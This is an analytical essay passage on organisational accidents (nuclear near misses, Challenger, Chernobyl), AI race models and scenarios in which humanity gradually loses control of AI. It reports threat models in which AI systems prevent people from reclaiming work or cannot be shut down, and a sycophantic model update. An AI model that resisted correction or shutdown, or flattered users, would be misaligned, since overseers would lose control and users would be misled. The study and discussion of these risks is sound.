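Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He studied how the US military handled nuclear weapons during the Cold War, a case that seemed to favour the optimistic theory. The armed forces had discipline, money and strong reasons to be careful, and no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident. Sagan looked for near misses that this record might not show, and asked which theory explained them better.

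Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) describes an incident from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. An Atlas missile was ready for a test launch at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California when American forces went on higher alert. The air force armed other missiles at the base with nuclear warheads, then fired the test missile on schedule, even though Soviet observers might have mistaken it for an attack.

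A safeguard can also create the danger it is meant to prevent. In the 1960s, American bombers circled over the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If commanders lost contact with the base, the crew could tell them whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or a communications link had merely broken. In January 1968, one of these bombers caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The bombs' conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. If the bomber had crashed into the base, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the aircraft watching it at the same moment, as they expected to in a Soviet attack.

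Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. His conference abstract *Limits of safety* gives three reasons. Extra safety devices often produced hidden common-cause failures, tight coupling spread failures quickly, and people's narrow interests kept the organisation from learning. The third was Sagan's main addition to the theory. An officer whose career depends on a clean record, for example, has reason to explain a near miss away. Sagan did not blame incompetence, and wrote that the military had performed with "more success than we should have reasonably expected", in a passage quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

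Near misses are hard to interpret, because an optimist can count every one as a case in which some safeguard held. The absence of a nuclear explosion doesn't settle the matter either. *A Limit to Safety* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), compares people who rely on that record to a turkey that expects to be fed on Thanksgiving because it has been fed every day before. Sagan's findings count more heavily against the claim that reliable organisations stay safe by studying their near misses, because the organisation he examined often failed to do so.

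### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

Perrow's theory is about surprises, but engineers had worried for years about the part that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Perrow did not count the disaster as a normal accident and attributed it to large, avoidable mistakes. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's records and interviewed participants. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she described a less obvious cause that she called the normalisation of deviance.

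The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. The designers assumed that the gas would never damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that the gas had eroded one. They measured the damage, and later tests showed that a ring could still seal with deeper cuts than any they had seen in flight. Each joint also had a second ring in case the first failed. They judged the erosion an acceptable risk, and the shuttle kept flying.

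This was a reasonable decision by the standards of the time, but it changed what counted as normal. When erosion appeared again, engineers compared it with earlier erosion and with their calculated margin, although the original design had allowed for none. Each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement. In 1982, NASA formally recognised that the second ring might not work as a backup, because the joint flexed on ignition, but it issued a waiver and the flights continued. According to Dulac and colleagues, more than 3,000 waivers were in force at any time, and the shuttle had just over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it.

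In January 1985, a shuttle took off after an unusually cold spell in Florida, and engineers later found soot where hot gas had blown past an O-ring in a booster joint. That summer they discovered that on another flight the first O-ring in one joint had failed and the second had been damaged. NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for each flight. In July, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned his managers in writing that a joint failure could kill people.

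On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was far colder than for any previous shuttle launch. Thiokol's engineers told NASA in a conference call that the rubber rings in the booster joints would be slow to seal in the cold. They advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the rings on the coldest flight so far. NASA's managers attacked the argument, pointing out that nobody had proposed such a limit before and that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75 degrees. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, overruled their engineers and came back with a recommendation to launch. The next morning a joint failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

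The engineers had lost an argument they could have won with their own records. Their charts focused on flights with damage. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster included the undamaged flights too, and found damage on all four launches below 65 degrees but on only three of the twenty above. Nobody made that comparison during the call, and in NASA's culture a worry without numbers behind it carried little weight. OpenAI's testers were in a similar position when the GPT-4o update "felt" off to them.

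In Vaughan's account of Challenger, managers followed the rules, which made the process so hard to notice. She rejected the popular story that they knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw a harsher lesson from Challenger and similar disasters. They point out that people knew of the hazards beforehand, but organisational, political and economic pressures kept anyone from acting on them.

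Boisjoly's memo shows that by the summer of 1985 some competent people at Thiokol knew enough to call for a halt, so it is hard to clear the managers entirely. But replacing the managers that year might have changed little, because their successors would have inherited the same waivers and the same run of safe flights. A more dependable fix would have been a rule that made NASA stop whenever a part departed from its original design, however well the last flight had gone.

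### Chernobyl and the origin of safety culture

Three months after Challenger, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. The operators were testing a safety measure. They wanted to know whether the turbine, still spinning after a loss of outside power, could drive the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. During the preparations the reactor's power fell too far, and to raise it they withdrew most of the control rods, which limit the nuclear reaction. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged.

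The International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safety advisory group (INSAG) published its first report, INSAG-1, that September. The report relied heavily on what Soviet officials had presented in Vienna a few weeks earlier, and it stressed that the operators had broken rules by disabling safety systems, withdrawing too many control rods and running the reactor at too low a power. It is usually credited with introducing the term "safety culture".

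Six years later, with much more information from Soviet investigators, the group revised its account in INSAG-7. The control rods had graphite sections at their ends. When the rods entered the core from their fully raised position, the graphite at first strengthened the reaction in the lower part of the core, so pressing the shutdown button could briefly make matters worse. Specialists had noticed this effect at another plant in 1983, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous it was. The reactor also tended to gain power as its cooling water turned to steam. Some of the supposed violations, including running the reactor at low power, had not broken any rule in force at the time. INSAG-7 still criticised the operators, particularly for departing from the test plan, but it gave more weight to the design and to a poor safety culture among the Soviet designers, operators and regulators.

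A more cautious crew would probably have abandoned the test that night, but the flaw in the rods would have remained for another crew to encounter. The change between the two reports also shows how much an explanation can depend on who supplies the evidence. Perrow noted that investigators usually blame the operators first, because retraining or replacing them costs far less than redesigning a plant.

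Safety culture involves both carelessness and structure, because it consists of people's habits, which newcomers learn from the organisation they join. At Three Mile Island, a supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Anyone who started work there would soon have stopped noticing them. The President's Commission observed that after years without harm to the public, the belief that nuclear plants were safe had become a conviction.

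The term "safety culture" is easy to abuse, because anyone can diagnose a bad culture after an accident. Perrow describes a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia that government inspectors declared very safe. Shortly afterwards it released toxic gas, and the inspectors returned and called the plant an accident waiting to happen. A claim about safety culture is more credible if it rests on evidence that was observable beforehand, such as ignored alarms or repeated waivers.

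### How far the lessons apply to AI

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) list organisational failure as one of four main sources of catastrophic risk, alongside malicious use, competition and AI systems that escape control. Starting from Perrow's work, they argue that nuclear engineers still have accidents despite a well-established theory and parts tested to extremes. AI developers have neither, so they expect accidents and want labs to concentrate on keeping them from becoming catastrophes. From research on high reliability, they adopt a preoccupation with failure, the study of near misses and a workplace where staff can raise concerns without fear.

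Hendrycks and colleagues also tell an invented story about a lab whose chief risk officer warns that its safeguards are too weak for the next model. The chief executive answers that the officer made the same complaint last time and everything turned out fine. NASA reasoned the same way. The lab in the story faces some pressure from rivals, but Hendrycks and colleagues think such failures can happen without any. They cite Challenger, since the space race had largely ended by 1986. That example is weaker than they suggest. NASA had no close rival, but it needed frequent flights to justify its budget, as Dulac and colleagues describe.

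Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, following the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each slice covers the holes in the others. Kroll and colleagues object that this model treats failures as random. In real disasters, a single pressure, such as a deadline, may weaken every layer at once. Layers are still worth having, but a lab cannot reliably estimate the chance that they all fail by multiplying their separate failure rates.

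AI systems meet Perrow's condition of complexity fairly clearly. The trouble with the GPT-4o update, for example, came from combining changes that had each tested well. Developers cannot tell how a model will behave by inspecting its billions of numerical settings, and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that giving AI components a larger role makes the whole system harder to understand. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports a similar argument by Matthijs Maas, who added that AI systems interact very fast and that their designers have other goals besides safety.

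Coupling depends more on how people use the system. A chatbot that gives bad advice is loosely coupled to the world, because its user can think the advice over and its developer can restore an older version. An agent that can change live computer systems is much more tightly coupled, because each action may trigger the next before anyone reviews it. Developers can loosen the coupling by requiring approval for risky steps, limiting what the agent can access or slowing it down. These measures all make the agent less useful, a tradeoff that air traffic controllers also accept when they keep aircraft miles apart.

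AI labs are harder to compare with high-reliability organisations. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argued that in high-risk uses, people and AI together must function as such an organisation. But the navy, a standard example, had been landing aircraft on ships for about 75 years, with only a few major changes of method, and its crews understood nearly all the technical aspects of their work. AI labs replace their main products every few months and have no settled theory of how those products work. They can copy the crews' habit of reporting mistakes, but they lack the knowledge that crews used to judge which mistakes mattered.

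This gap also makes normalisation of deviance harder to detect. Eroded O-rings were plainly a deviation, because the design allowed for no erosion. A language model has no comparable specification. It does many odd things, most of them harmless, and its developers often have no agreed standard for deciding which are warning signs. Kroll and colleagues would object to overstating AI's novelty, and they are right that deadlines, incentives and suppressed bad news work much the same way in any industry. But those lessons are about organisations, and developers still lack a theory of the product.

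Perrow thought it was very hard to produce a catastrophe, even by accident. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over twenty years that could have been as deadly. None was as deadly, because the wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest houses happened to be favourable. Most AI accidents may stay small for similar reasons. But each of those leaks happened at a single plant, whereas a fault in a widely used AI model is present wherever the model runs, so favourable conditions in one place do not protect the others.

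## How competition reduces caution

Unlike NASA when it launched Challenger, AI labs have several close rivals, and many people expect this competition to make each lab less careful than it would be on its own. If a lab spends an extra three months testing a model, a competitor may release one in the meantime. If customers and investors then move to the competitor, competition would be a structural cause of harm that more careful managers could do little to prevent, because their lab would fall behind and a less careful one would take the lead.

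Competition does not always reduce caution. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market first, yet they put new medicines through years of trials. Mathematical models help identify when competition has this effect, and a recent experiment tested how people behave in such a race.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple, often-cited model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's level of safety. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

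The teams value these outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who builds the AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams each know their own capability and the other's, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it has to work out when the rival would try to overtake it.

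1. If the leader wins with safety s, the rival gets 1 − e when the AI works and 0 when it doesn't. On average that is worth (1 − e)s.
2. To overtake, the rival has to make up the lead by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Winning that way is worth almost s − D.
3. The rival therefore holds back as long as s − D is no more than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader has no reason to be less safe than this limit, so it chooses

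s = min(1, D/e).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula without writing out the algebra. If the leader is ahead by 0.2, a fifth of the distance between no precautions and complete safety, and enmity is 0.5, its safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. If enmity is 1, its safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 per cent. Disaster is the most likely result in both cases, although nobody in the model considers any outcome worse.

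The teams know the odds exactly and overlook nothing, so going ahead anyway would look like recklessness in legal terms. But a more careful leader would not remove the danger. If the leader made a binding promise of complete safety, the rival would win with a safety level just under 0.8, and the risk would fall from 60 to about 20 per cent. Without a binding promise, the leader would be tempted to give up a little safety to win, the rival would respond in kind, and they would end up back at a safety level of 0.4.

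With an enmity of 0.5, the leader would lose nothing by making such a promise, because its expected payoff is 0.4 whether it wins with a safety level of 0.4 or lets the rival win with a level of 0.8. With an enmity of 1, it would get nothing from letting the rival win. So even in a model designed to show the force of competition, one careful team can make a large difference if it can commit itself and does not hate losing too much.

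### More teams and more information

The general version of the model allows any number of teams, each with a randomly assigned capability. Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations, in which teams know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's. A team that knows its own staff and budget well may still not know its capability, because it may not know how hard the problem is.

The table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 1, in a race where differences in capability can affect the score up to twice as much as differences in safety.

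| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make a race more dangerous because they shrink the leader's lead. There is an exception when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win.

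Armstrong and colleagues found that teams can become less careful when they know more about each other's capabilities. Two teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's take every precaution, because the added danger would cancel out any gain from cutting corners. When both teams' capabilities are known, the leader cuts safety sharply if its rival is close behind. They concluded that "we'd be better off not knowing", though they also found that at low enmity, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

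This result concerns knowledge of a rival's capabilities, so it doesn't count against letting outsiders check a rival's precautions, which could reassure a lab that nobody is skimping on safety to get ahead. Checks on the research itself may have mixed effects. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), they slow the race during development but destabilize the final stage, when one competitor may suddenly break away.

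Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing the danger by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, which would lower enmity or the number of teams. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the case for fewer teams. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts the industry towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms in the model race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

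*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how companies could have reason to race for a prize with a negative value. A company might think its own system is worse than no system at all, but still release it because a rival's system would be worse for the company.

### What the result depends on

Three assumptions do most of the work in Armstrong and colleagues' model:

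- **Safety always costs speed.** Every precaution lowers a team's score.
- **The winner takes all.** The second AI to arrive counts for nothing.
- **A disaster harms everyone equally.** The team that causes it fares no worse than the others.

The model also assumes that any team can achieve complete safety by going slowly enough. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, the model is too optimistic. On the other hand, it leaves out the possibility that nobody builds the AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree on a moratorium on superintelligence.

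Askell and her colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, thought the most plausible explanation for drug companies' caution was that unsafe products cost those companies a great deal through regulation, lawsuits and lost customers. Together these pressures raise the minimum level of safety. AI companies face the same pressures, but Askell and her colleagues judged them to be weaker.

Armstrong and colleagues did not include customers, courts or regulators, but all three are easy to add to the case with two teams and a lead of 0.2:

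- Suppose customers prefer reliable products enough to make up for half the ground that a team loses by being careful. To overtake, the rival then has to cut its safety twice as far, so the effect is the same as doubling the lead.
- Suppose a team that causes a disaster has to pay a penalty P, measured on the same scale as the prize. The rival now holds back as long as (s − D) − P(1 − s + D) is no more than (1 − e)s. The leader's safety becomes (D + P + PD)/(e + P), or 1 if that is lower.
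- Suppose the law forbids any safety level below 0.6. The leader can then go up to 0.8, because a rival that is 0.2 behind cannot legally undercut it.

| Change to the race | Risk at e = 0.5 | Risk at e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 80% |
| The lead doubles to 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| Customers make up half the cost of precautions | 20% | 60% |
| The penalty for a disaster is half the value of the prize | 20% | 47% |
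| The law requires a safety level of 0.6 | 20% | 20% |

The numbers are only illustrations, but they show that competition leads to low safety only under particular conditions. Of these changes, only the legal minimum works equally well however much the teams dislike each other. It is harder to say how far each change is possible for AI.

### When competition rewards safety

Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. Askell and colleagues compare AI models to aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor way to learn about irreversible failures. Customers also care mostly about harm to themselves. Faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver, but pedestrians have no say in which car the driver buys.

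Customer preferences can even make models less reliable. An update to GPT-4o made it sycophantic partly because OpenAI rewarded the model for answers that users liked. Customers probably demand reliability most where a failure would be quick, visible and expensive for them, as when an agent deletes a company's files. Their demand gives a lab much less reason to guard against a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people.

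Liability, by contrast, can make a company pay for harm to strangers. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so companies may give too little weight to the very worst outcomes, as Askell and colleagues point out. A lawsuit also requires a working court and a surviving defendant. The penalty in the model may therefore be close to zero for a catastrophe.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* responds to this objection. It treats the race to AGI as nearly winner-takes-all and concludes that racing is the only rational strategy, even if everyone could die. But it finds that well-designed liability can deter a company from releasing an unsafe system. A company cannot tell in advance whether a misaligned system will do limited damage or destroy everything, since both come from the same underlying failure. A company that fears being sued for limited damage therefore has to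 take precautions that also reduce the chance of the worst case.

That argument is convincing to the extent that the same precautions prevent both kinds of harm. It is weaker if a company can cheaply suppress the failures that lead to lawsuits without fixing their cause.

Regulators could set a minimum level of safety, but they would have to measure it. Askell and colleagues doubted in 2019 that anyone, including the developers, could accurately estimate the expected harm from a particular AI system. They also warned that companies can move to countries with looser rules, so governments compete to attract them. A legal minimum that binds only one of the two teams would not have the effect shown in the table.

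A larger lead reduces the competitive pressure on the leader. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can be completely safe once its lead is at least as large as the enmity. Askell and colleagues noted a similar effect in races with no finishing line, where the front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed the further ahead it is. But they added that even a company certain to be first would invest in safety only as far as customers, courts and regulators made it worthwhile.

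The winner may also gain less than the model assumes. Companies that enter a market later can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes, and they may face clearer rules. Askell and colleagues accepted that these advantages might outweigh those of being first, and described their paper as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if competing powers race to AGI, it is not obvious that the winner would gain a decisive advantage over the losers. Those who favour racing may therefore overrate the prize as well as underrate the danger. In the model, a smaller prize means lower enmity, because coming second is less of a loss.

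If companies would all prefer a safer race, they might agree to one. According to Askell and colleagues, companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, when they would all gain a lot from cooperating, and when they would all lose a lot otherwise. Cooperation is also more likely if a company loses little when others break the agreement and gains little by breaking it itself. The companies could still compete on everything except safety. To study the worst case, Askell and colleagues treated companies as if they cared only about profit, but they did not believe this and warned that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

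### An experiment with paired players

These models assume that people work out their interests and act on them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a new technology. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half.

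Unsafe choices also paid more in the short run. If both players chose safe, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

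Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe. For a player who always chose unsafe, it was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A setback did not hurt the other player, which reverses one of the assumptions in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If people respond to personal risk, this design should encourage caution.

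The payoffs still created a strong temptation to choose unsafe. In a nine-round game, two players who always chose safe would earn 59 units each. With a maximum risk of 60 per cent, two who always chose unsafe would earn only about 27 each on average. But a single unsafe choice against a consistently safe opponent could win a player the whole prize. It carried a risk of about 7 per cent and was worth about 103 units on average. With a maximum risk of 10 per cent there was no real dilemma, because two players who always chose unsafe could expect slightly more than two who always chose safe.

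Fernández Domingos and Han analysed the choices 338 people made from the second round on. Participants chose the unsafe option 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted before the experiment that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found no difference. They had also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict their behaviour in the race, but it did not.

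The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. This makes the comparison with the other groups less reliable. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the new group, for example, but 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. When the researchers allowed for nationality and other characteristics, they could no longer clearly distinguish the groups.

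The main conclusions come from unplanned analyses. People were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. In one of the simpler analyses, their odds of choosing it more than doubled. This fits the idea that one company's corner-cutting spreads to its rivals. But the link was much weaker, and only of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.057), in another analysis that allowed for some groups of players being less cautious than others from the start.

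The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe. This effect was barely statistically significant when the analysis accounted for each player's first choice (p = 0.048), and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe while their opponent chose safe, the estimated effect was reversed, with those who were ahead more likely to choose unsafe again.

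A more important limitation for the question of competition is that everyone in the experiment had a rival, as Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge, so it cannot show how people would have behaved without one. Participants working alone towards a fixed target might have chosen the unsafe option just as often, since it was faster and paid better in every round.

Earlier experiments help fill this gap, though they were about contests in general rather than technology with accumulating risks. Fernández Domingos and Han summarise them as showing that people often take more risks when doing so improves their position relative to others, when they are unlikely to win, and when the winner takes a larger share. The size of the effect depends on the rules of the contest and on who is playing. The experiments make it plausible that a race for a large prize makes people less cautious, but they give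 little idea how strongly such a race would affect executives who answer to a board and might harm millions of people.

### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics". On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its severity at 3.49 on average, level with the two other highest-rated risks, dangerous AI capabilities and the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance that it would lead to catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 at 16.6 per cent. They expected this to fall to 7 per cent if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective measures, one of the largest drops for any risk.

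Many of the outcomes the experts had in mind may have fallen far short of mass death or loss of control, because the study counted either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and just 68 of the 272 listed competitive dynamics. When all 272 could name their three greatest concerns, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers. The study also notes that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions.

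A more basic problem is that the specialists had to assume that racing makes developers less careful, because the study defined competitive dynamics as a race between developers or states that increases the risk of their releasing "unsafe and error-prone systems". Their answers show how much damage they expect if that assumption is true, which is useful for setting priorities, but they are not independent evidence for it. The figure of 16.6 per cent also isn't competition's share of the total danger, because a single disaster, such as a cyberattack by an AI system that a lab had released too early, could count under several headings.

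The experts' written comments are more informative about causes. One expert expected firms to release models even when they knew serious harm was likely, as car and chemical companies had done, and thought the pressure would be stronger in AI because the winner takes all. Another pointed out that competition also affects governments, since companies in a race lobby for weaker rules. Experts assigned most of the responsibility for managing AI risks to developers and governments, and the study concludes that competition could weaken both at the same time, which engineers would call a common-cause failure.

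One expert disagreed with the gloomier comments and thought there were "very easy things industry can do to cool race dynamics". Developers would all suffer from the public reaction to an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, so they have a shared interest in preventing one. The expert suggested that developers set up a mutual insurance company, owned by the developers it insures, which would set minimum standards and check that members met them. In terms of the race model, this would combine a penalty with a minimum level of safety. The expert was less certain about competition between countries.

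## How control could be lost without anyone making an error

In the race model, each team knowingly accepts some risk of disaster to win. Some researchers think people could lose control of AI without anyone knowingly taking such a risk. In their scenarios, managers, officials and customers are competent, mean well and make choices that are sensible from their own position. If this can happen, replacing careless people with careful ones would not prevent it.

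### Goals that are easy to measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano notes that trial and error works only for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep whatever works, but it cannot use this method to find out whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier than reducing actual crime. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expects it to make people much better at reaching measurable goals, while progress on harder-to-measure goals lags.

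People would therefore hand tasks to AI systems along with a measure of success, such as profit for a company or the number of complaints for a police force. Each handover makes sense because the systems score better than people do, and at first what people care about may improve too. A police force might reduce complaints by solving more crimes. Later it may be easier to hide failures or discourage people from complaining, and a system trained to reduce complaints is rewarded just as much for that.

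Normally somebody would notice and step in, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Christiano expects such repairs to work for a while. But in his scenario, the economy eventually becomes too complex for people to work out the repairs themselves, so they give that job to AI too, with another measurable goal. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. People really are getting richer, so even well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may be no "discrete point" at which they agree that something is.

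Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that people who hand the world's work to AI systems would eventually be unable to reverse the change. Once something like 100 billion AI employees were doing the work, people would have nobody else to do it, and the AI systems could stop them from taking it back.

Christiano presents this scenario as what may happen if developers fail to solve alignment. Although that is a failure, the scenario has no point at which a careful user would clearly have refused the next handover.

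### Processes that continue whoever takes part

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argued that any one user's refusal may make little difference. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he described processes that continue when someone drops out and do not depend on who does which part. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Any of them can lead the way, and if one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to keep one person away.

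Critch's main scenario begins with software that helps managers run companies. Companies that use it make more money and the others fall behind, so managers hand over more and more decisions and finally their jobs, in return for generous retirement packages. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, because people are too slow, and sell the public plenty of cheap goods. Eventually they use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and by then nobody can shut them down.

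Several institutions ought to catch the problem in time, but Critch describes how each fails. Auditors lose the paper trail when the companies switch to digital currencies. Competition law is meant to prevent harm to consumers, but consumers are doing well. Board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. Governments with strict rules lose business to governments with looser ones.

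Critch then varies the story. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves. The outcome stays the same because competition still rewards whoever replaces slow people with fast machines. Blaming the companies for this outcome suggests giving each of them better goals, while blaming the competition suggests reducing it. Critch considers both explanations accurate and both remedies valuable.

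The variations clarify his idea but are not evidence for it, since he wrote all the endings. They also all assume that the companies' real objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" that came out of training for productive business practices. This assumption matters because a company whose AI truly served its shareholders would not use up the air they breathe.

### Gradual disempowerment

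*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) relies less on this assumption. It argues that people could permanently lose control even if every AI system met the goals its operator set. David Krueger, who had objected to calling AI catastrophes accidents, is a co-author.

On this account, economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The more important reason is that these systems have never been able to work without people. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee because they want to earn money, and customers can pay for it because they earn money too. In the United States, labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. Nobody designed this dependence as a safeguard, and it is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

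| System | What people hand over | Why it pays | What has limited the harm so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work, investment and purchasing decisions | AI is cheap to copy and works without rest, and firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind | Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages |
| Culture | Art, news, advice and companionship | AI is patient, cheap and adapts to each person | Ideas that ruin the communities that hold them tend to die out |
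| State | Administration, policing, defence and the drafting of laws | Rival states do the same, and AI systems do not take bribes | Governments need taxpayers, and soldiers can refuse orders |

As AI takes over the work, the limits in the last column weaken. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue. Such a government does not need to tax its citizens, so it can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and give less attention to everyone else. But even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and AI could end that dependence too.

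A healthy system may not be able to correct a failing one. If wages collapsed, for example, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because it repairs the economy by relying on the government just when it has less reason to listen to citizens. Companies can also use their profits to influence politics and culture, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

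In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but no longer decide anything important. In the extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities. People and institutions can bring about either outcome without planning it, just by following their "local incentives".

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause a catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

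Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos have wrecked public debate, household devices are full of security holes, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. Then a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of news riot, and governments are too busy with problems at home to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

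The attackers in this story intend harm, but they cause only the trigger, a blackout from which a healthier society might have recovered. Gradual disempowerment needs no trigger, although *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups it with accumulative risk. The paper classifies both as unintentional and caused by many agents.

After a decisive catastrophe, any survivors could ask who built the system and which precautions they skipped. An accumulative catastrophe results from a huge number of decisions, most of which bring some benefit and add almost nothing to the danger. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that even a rule against running a significant risk of disaster may not help, because it might forbid the whole series of decisions but permit each one.

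Vredenburgh models such a catastrophe on a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. While other banks still had cash to spare, a bank that ran short could borrow from them, so there were no failures to prompt stricter rules. NASA's engineers, by contrast, had seen damaged O-rings before the Challenger disaster.

Someone can still be at fault, because a regulator responsible for the stability of the whole financial system can be negligent even if no single bank is. Central banks now use stress tests to find out whether banks could survive a sudden shock, and Vredenburgh thinks researchers should develop ways to measure how vulnerable societies are to AI.

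### Would honest AI advisers prevent it?

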